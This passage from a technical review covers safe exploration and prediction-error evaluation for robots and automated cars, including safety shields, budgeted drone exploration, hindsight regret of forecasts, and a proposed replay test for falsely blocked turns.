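Planning around the shield lowered the cost by 19% here too. The statistical evidence was weaker than in the simulations with reacting drivers, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the lack of reactions. With a shield in place, relying on a wrongly predicted reaction made the car less efficient but did not cause collisions.

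Each planner also had five trials with one-tenth-scale cars at a Honda test track. The other car was programmed to make way with a certain probability. The new planner performed nearly as well as one that received the other car's actual plans. In a representative set of trials, a planner that did not try to learn was too cautious to overtake, while one that probed without considering the shield triggered an emergency manoeuvre and swerved. Five trials are too few for precise comparisons.

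### Exploring only within a budget

Dual control can also reduce uncertainty about the machine itself. Suppose air resistance slows a drone by $C v^2$, where $v$ is its speed and $C$ is an unknown coefficient between 0 and 1. Gusts can change its acceleration by up to 0.5 metres per second squared in either direction, so they can hide a difference of up to 1 between the accelerations that two values of $C$ predict. At 1 metre per second, any two possible values of $C$ could fit the same data. At 5 metres per second, any value that fits the data is within $1/5^2 = 0.04$ of the true one. A drone that flies slowly because its drag is uncertain may therefore never reduce that uncertainty.

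*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) presents a system that lets a drone explore only after a safety check. At each planning step, the system computes a backup path that is safe for every value of the unknown coefficients still considered possible. It then generates detours that would reveal more about the coefficients and rejoin the backup path. It rejects any detour that might be unsafe or would exceed a cost budget. From the rest, it chooses the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most, with a preference for short detours. If no detour passes, the drone follows the backup path.

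In a simulation with one unknown drag coefficient, a six-second detour helped narrow the coefficient's range by 88%, and the mission's cost was 82.5% of what it was under the original backup plan. With two unknown coefficients, the cost was 81.3% of the backup plan's. The drone was in a narrow corridor where many detours failed the safety check, so the range of one coefficient shrank by only 34%.

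Naveed and colleagues say their system explores only when doing so brings a verifiable improvement. But the system checks only safety, the predicted reduction in uncertainty, and whether the cost stays within 110% of the baseline, so a detour could pass even if it slightly raised the mission's cost. They leave the link between lower uncertainty and lower cost to future work.

The baseline in that study never updated its estimates, so the savings combine the value of learning and exploring. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) added a passive learner, which updates its estimates from ordinary driving or flying but never detours for information. Their tests used three drone courses with unknown drag and a simulated race car with unknown tyre grip.

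| Method | Drone, course 1 | Drone, course 2 | Drone, course 3 | Race car, one lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.7 s | 16.0 s | 15.9 s | 244.9 s |
| Passive learning | 10.8 s | 11.8 s | 11.7 s | 77.1 s |
| Bonus for information | 14.0 s | 12.0 s | 11.9 s | 77.9 s |
| Exploration within a budget | 10.0 s | 11.6 s | 11.5 s | 76.4 s |

Passive learning produced nearly all of the improvement. On the race track, it saved 167.8 seconds, and exploration saved another 0.7. Racing already pushes the tyres hard enough to reveal their grip. Exploration helped most on the first drone course, where it saved 0.8 seconds beyond the 7.9 from passive learning. Exploration should matter more when the ordinary task reveals little, as with a drone that flies slowly or a driver whose willingness to give way shows only when someone asks for room.

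The method with a bonus for information ended with less uncertainty than the budgeted method on every course, but it was always slower. In the race, it spent 71 seconds on informative driving, compared with 10.5 for the budgeted method.

Exploration also used some of the permitted risk. In separate tests on a slippery track, Naveed and colleagues varied the failure probability allowed at each planning step. At 1%, the car stayed within its tyre-force limits throughout the eight-second test. At 5%, the setting used for the lap times, the system accepted a more informative manoeuvre and the car exceeded those limits.

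### Computation, models and the people being probed

Branching plans take a lot of computation. With four sampled reactions per person and two branching steps, a tree has 16 branches for one person and 4,096 for three. Hu and Fisac's planner averaged 0.48 seconds per decision with one person and 4.03 seconds with three, both longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time step. The version for the model cars needed less than 0.1 seconds, but it planned around only one other car.

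Keeping the reaction model out of the safety check limits both the harm from a wrong model and the benefit of having one. Hu and Fisac describe a shield that, like set-based prediction, accounts for every action the person could take. In the hall, such a shield would still keep the robot out of the 1.5-metre gap, because people might not step aside. To let the robot through, the designer has to assume some cooperation in the safety check and accept the risk that someone does not cooperate.

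Probing also puts pressure on other people, because it works by making them respond. In Hu and Fisac's overtaking simulation, the car approached the other driver along the middle of the road to find out which lane the driver would take. The objectives of their planner and the later version with a shield cover only the robot's own performance. In the earlier example, edging out saves the car 1.4 seconds on average and makes the other driver slow down 45% of the time. If slowing down delays the driver by 2 seconds, the average combined saving falls to 0.5 seconds, and if it delays them by 4, the probe wastes more time than it saves. The intersection study accounted for these delays with a penalty for making other vehicles brake.

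## Judging a predictor by the regret it causes

An engineer who replaces a prediction module needs to know whether the agent will lose less return with the new one. The usual score for forecasts of other road users is average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions. This error is a poor guide to margin regret because it weights every metre equally.

Suppose the mask permits a turn only if every oncoming car will be at least 10 metres away when the turn ends. Five cars are in view, and the nearest will be 10.5 metres away at that moment. One prediction module is off by 10 metres for a car that will be 120 metres away and exact for the other four, so its average error is 2 metres, and the mask permits the turn. Another module places every car 1 metre too close. Its average error is only 1 metre, but it puts the nearest car at 9.5 metres, so the mask blocks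 the turn, which is the only good action.

The direction of an error matters too. A module that placed every car 1 metre too far away would have the same average error and permit this turn, but it would also permit turns that are too tight.

### Scoring decisions in hindsight

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura had asked for a more careful characterisation of the regret that prediction modules cause. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, gave an early direct answer. After a drive, they recompute the reward of each action sequence the planner could have chosen, using what the other road users actually did. The hindsight regret of a decision is

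$$\max_a R(a,h) - R(a_{\text{taken}},h),$$

where $h$ is the recorded behaviour of the others and $R$ is the planner's own reward. A forecast error that does not change the car's choice adds nothing to this score.

The plain version can rank a swerve as worse than a crash. In one simulated scene, the car predicts that a stopped truck will pull away, starts a lane change and crashes. In another, it swerves sharply at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic. The crash has a regret of 11.4 and the swerve 11.7.

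Nakamura and colleagues argue that a unit of reward does not mean the same thing in every scene. They therefore convert rewards into probabilities,

$$P(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{R(a,h)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a',h)}},$$

and subtract the probability of the action taken from that of the best action. The crash then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This version also works for planners that assign probabilities to actions without using an explicit reward. In a trial with a small wheeled robot, a wrong forecast that brought it too close to a pedestrian scored 0.307, and one that made no difference scored 0.053.

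The new scale has a ceiling, however. If the action taken falls short of the best by $g$ units of reward, its score is

$$P_{\text{best}}\,(1 - e^{-g}).$$

A shortfall of 5 gives 99% of the maximum. Both shortfalls are above 11, so both scores nearly equal the probability of the best action. The crash scores higher because the best action had a higher probability in that scene, not because crashing was a worse mistake. If four manoeuvres had avoided the crash equally well, it could have scored no more than 0.25.

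### Finding the costly errors

Nakamura and colleagues compared average displacement error with regret on 96 simulated 20-second scenes. The 20 scenes with the highest error and the 20 with the highest regret overlapped by only 35%. In one scene with high error and low regret, the car repeatedly predicted that a distant vehicle would change lanes, but this did not affect how the car drove.

The plain and probability-based versions agreed on 19 of their 20 scenes. For the remaining scene, the plain version picked one in which the car drove slightly too cautiously near stationary vehicles, while the probability-based version picked one in which the car drove through stopped traffic. A study of margin regret needs to detect mild over-caution, but one scene is too little evidence that the probability-based version generally misses it.

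The researchers then tested whether high-regret scenes make better training data. They held out 20 scenes and retrained part of the predictor on selections from the other 76. The table shows the results on the three held-out scenes with high regret, averaged over three training runs.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Probability-based regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
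| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the high-regret scenes reduced collision cost much more than retraining on randomly chosen scenes, but both led to the same regret. The ceiling may explain this, since a milder collision has a lower collision cost but can have almost the same regret score. Three test scenes are too few to settle either comparison. Retraining on all 76 scenes worked best, so the main benefit of selection is that it needs less data.

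Unlike margin regret, hindsight regret also counts waits that were right given what the car knew at the time. This matters less when an engineer compares two modules in the same traffic, because the best action in hindsight is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\text{regret}_A - \text{regret}_B = R(a_B,h) - R(a_A,h).$$

The difference is the reward gained by switching modules. The engineer still has to compare collision rates, because a module that permits risky turns will look good as long as none ends in a crash.

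### Errors that reach the decision

Hindsight regret requires the decisions of a running planner. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, propose a measure that engineers can calculate from recorded predictions alone. They study world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will change after each action. Their decision-relevant prediction error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

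where $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the prediction for part $j$ of the state after $t$ steps and $s_{t,j}$ is its true value. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much the best achievable return changes, on average, when only part $j$ changes. It is zero for anything that has no bearing on the task.

They tested the measure in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a flickering light and two moving objects, none of which affects the task.

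The researchers controlled where the errors fell by taking the exact rules of the world and adding noise to the relevant numbers, the irrelevant numbers or both. They tried 48 combinations. The planner searched four moves ahead with the noisy model, made the first move and then searched again from the true state.

A model with noise only on the irrelevant numbers had a total error of 0.151, and its agent reached the goal in 97% of trials, as often as with the exact model. A model with noise mostly on the relevant numbers had almost the same total error, 0.152, but its agent reached the goal in only 37% of trials. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for decision-relevant error. (At −1, a larger error would always mean less success.) Adding seven learned models weakened these correlations to −0.25 and −0.84.

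The success rate fell faster as the noise on positions grew. It was 97% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 cells, 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. The planner rounds positions to whole cells, so small errors disappear but larger ones put the agent in the wrong cell. The safety margin in the corridor example had a similar threshold. Relevant noise also did more harm when the planner searched further ahead, because errors accumulated with each imagined move.

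An error that is harmless in one task may be serious in another. In a second task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Adding noise to the colour reduced success from 97% to 82%. Equally strong noise on the flickering light left success at 97%, although that model's total error was slightly larger.

The measure was a much worse guide to planning success for the learned models. Among the seven neural networks, total error and decision-relevant error each had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to plan better. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, reached the goal in 4% of trials, while one with an error of 0.383 reached it in 70%. The low-error network had trained without the irrelevant numbers, and when the planner fed its predictions back into it, they drifted into unfamiliar states. Seven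 networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a low score does not guarantee good decisions.

A low average error can also hide a large error on a rare but essential event. Another network learned from random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average error was small for every number it predicted. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying", below the 0.5 at which the door opens. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable, and the agent never succeeded. In traffic, the equivalent might be the occasional driver who speeds up to close a gap. Wang, Fan and Huang got their best learned model, with 79% success, by giving key pickups and door openings extra weight in training.

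Engineers also need to know which parts of the state are relevant. When the researchers tried to estimate the weights from data, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the measure predicted success no better than total error. Adding only the colour to the six correct numbers weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three relevant numbers did no harm, but only because all six had comparable noise.

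A traffic mask makes this easier because engineers know what its safety check uses. For the turn across traffic, they could measure errors in the predicted arrival times of vehicles that cross the car's path and give extra weight to cases close to the mask's limit.

### Training a predictor on its own drift

Tests that start from recorded positions miss errors that build up once a predictor is in use. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, study networks that predict where the car itself will go. When the network is in use, the car follows the first part of the prediction and ends up slightly off the recorded path, and the network has to predict again from there. Yadav and colleagues note that planners can absorb such errors with conservative buffers, but that these buffers reduce efficiency.

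Their alternative is closed-loop training. The network predicts the next six seconds, the simulated car follows that prediction for two seconds, and the network predicts again from the car's new position. Training pulls each prediction towards the recorded path, so the network learns to correct its drift. The researchers also stop the training signal from passing back through the car's earlier movements. Otherwise the network could adjust an earlier prediction to make the next one easier, without learning to recover. The "regret" in their title refers to this shortcut, not to lost return.

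On nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, ordinary and closed-loop training gave almost the same collision rate (2.97% and 2.96%) when the network predicted all six seconds at once. When it made a new prediction every half second, closed-loop training reduced the collision rate from 3.95% to 3.08% and the off-road rate from 5.65% to 1.86%. On recordings of dense intersections, the collision rate fell from 4.46% to 2.92%. A test with a single long prediction would not have shown most of this benefit.

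These networks predict the car's own path, so the results do not show whether closed-loop training would reduce false blocks caused by forecasts of other drivers. Still, they suggest testing a prediction module in the situations the masked agent reaches, which may differ from those in the recordings.

### Bounds that link forecast error to regret

Under suitable assumptions, forecast error does limit regret. Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics*, consider a drone that follows a moving target by forecasting its next $N$ positions. They compare it with a clairvoyant controller that knows how the target will move. Using the performance difference lemma, they show that

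$$\text{regret}_T \le K \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert y_{t+j} - \hat{y}_{t+j} \rVert,$$

where $y_{t+j}$ is the target's true position and $\hat{y}_{t+j}$ the forecast made at time $t$. The constant $K$ combines how strongly the drone's controls respond to a change in the forecast with how much a change in the controls can cost. If no forecast is ever wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the average regret per step is at most $KN\varepsilon$.

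The proof requires the controls to change gradually with the forecast, and a mask violates this condition. In the example with five cars, a 1-metre error switched the action from turning to waiting. If the car had been closer to the limit, a 1-centimetre error would have caused the same switch and the same regret. No fixed $K$ can bound such a jump, so this bound does not apply to masked agents.

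Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, derive a bound for an automated car that plans $L$ steps ahead using predictions of a human driver's actions. If each prediction has an average error of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the lost value is at most

$$\gamma^L \mu_v + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (V_{\max} + l R_{\max})\,\gamma^l \sqrt{k_l^2\mu^2 + k_l\sigma^2}, \qquad k_l = \frac{l(l+1)}{2},$$

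for an action described by a single number. Here $\mu_v$ is the average error in the car's estimate of value beyond the planning horizon, and $V_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest possible value and reward. A longer horizon shrinks the first term but adds more forecast error, so planning further ahead helps only up to a point.

The bound penalises consistent errors more heavily than random ones. Ten steps ahead, it multiplies the average error by 55 and the standard deviation by only 7.4, because random errors partly cancel. In a numerical example, Wang, Fang and Zhang halved the average error, and regret fell from about 4,000 to 1,800. (Their text calls this a 30% reduction, but it is 55%.)

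The formula is less useful for estimating the size of the loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum reward of 1, an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum reaches 11.3 at a horizon of five steps. No policy can earn more than 10 in that setting, so the bound provides no information.

The same forecast error can also cause more regret in one state than in another. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) study robots that reuse an old plan for several steps, and their bound multiplies forecast error by how strongly the surroundings amplify small deviations. For example, when a robot arm pushes a door near its hinge, a small movement of the hand turns the door a long way. Over five steps, a deviation that grows by 20% per step becomes about 2.5 times as large, while one that shrinks by 20% per step falls to about a third of its original size.

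Regret can fall even as forecasts get worse. Navsalkar and colleagues tested a target that fled faster as the drone came closer. Over the run, the average forecast error rose and the average regret fell. The clairvoyant controller stayed closer to the target, which made the target flee faster, so the controller spent far more effort on the chase. Regret fell because this extra effort worsened the benchmark's result. The proof assumes that the target's path does not depend on the drone, so it does not cover this case. Drivers also react to the car, so a test in traffic should report the returns of both the agent and the benchmark, not just the difference.

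### A test for false blocks

None of these studies counts false blocks. An engineer could do so by applying the idea of hindsight scoring to the mask itself:

1. At every decision, record the state, the forecast, the blocked actions and the action taken.
2. Simulate each blocked action while the other road users move as they actually did. Check for collisions, and check that the car could still have stayed safe afterwards.
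3. Group the blocked actions by situation, and count a group as false blocks if its collision rate is reliably below the permitted risk.
4. Price each false block at $V - Q$, where $V$ is the value of the best safe action and $Q$ the value of the action the car took instead.

Turns must be grouped because a single replay proves little. A turn with a 5% collision risk will replay without a collision 19 times out of 20. Suppose the risk limit is 1% and 1,000 blocked turns into similar gaps are replayed, with four collisions. The 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is then about 0.9%, so the mask should not have blocked turns of this kind. If there were no collisions, about 300 replays would be enough to show that the risk is below the limit at the same confidence level.

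Weighting each block by the regret it causes excludes blocks that cause none. The action values used to calculate regret should come from an agent that has the same sensors but was trained in simulation under a more accurate mask, because the masked agent's own estimates are unreliable for actions it has never been able to try.

Both values must also assume the best safe behaviour from the next step onwards. Suppose a turn is safe for five decision steps of 0.2 seconds, the mask blocks it each time, and the next safe gap comes 8 seconds after the first block. Each of the first four blocks adds 0.2 seconds of delay, because the turn is still safe one step later. The fifth adds 7.2 seconds, which brings the total to the actual delay of 8 seconds. Counting the whole remaining wait for every block would give 38 seconds.

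As the corridor example showed, this total misses losses in states where the mask removes nothing. To include them, the engineer has to add up $V - Q$ over all decisions. The engineer also has to check that the permitted actions are safe, because a new module can reduce false blocks by underestimating danger.

Replay cannot show how other people would have reacted. The oncoming driver in the recording saw the car wait. If the car had turned, the driver might have braked, so some collisions in the replay would not have happened. A driver might also have sped up or swerved, so some turns that look safe in the replay might have been unsafe.

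Physical limits can settle the extreme cases. If an oncoming car travels at 13.4 metres per second and can accelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, it covers at most 117 metres during a five-second turn. Any gap longer than 8.7 seconds is therefore safe whatever the driver does, and a mask that demands 10 seconds falsely blocks some turns. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop, so a gap shorter than 1.8 seconds is too short even if the driver cooperates.

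Between 1.8 and 8.7 seconds, the answer depends on how the driver reacts. The engineer can judge these blocks only with controlled trials or a simulator whose drivers react realistically, and such a simulator is difficult to build. Yadav and colleagues tried to make the surrounding vehicles react by predicting each vehicle's movement towards its recorded destination, but the vehicles mostly repeated their recorded paths.
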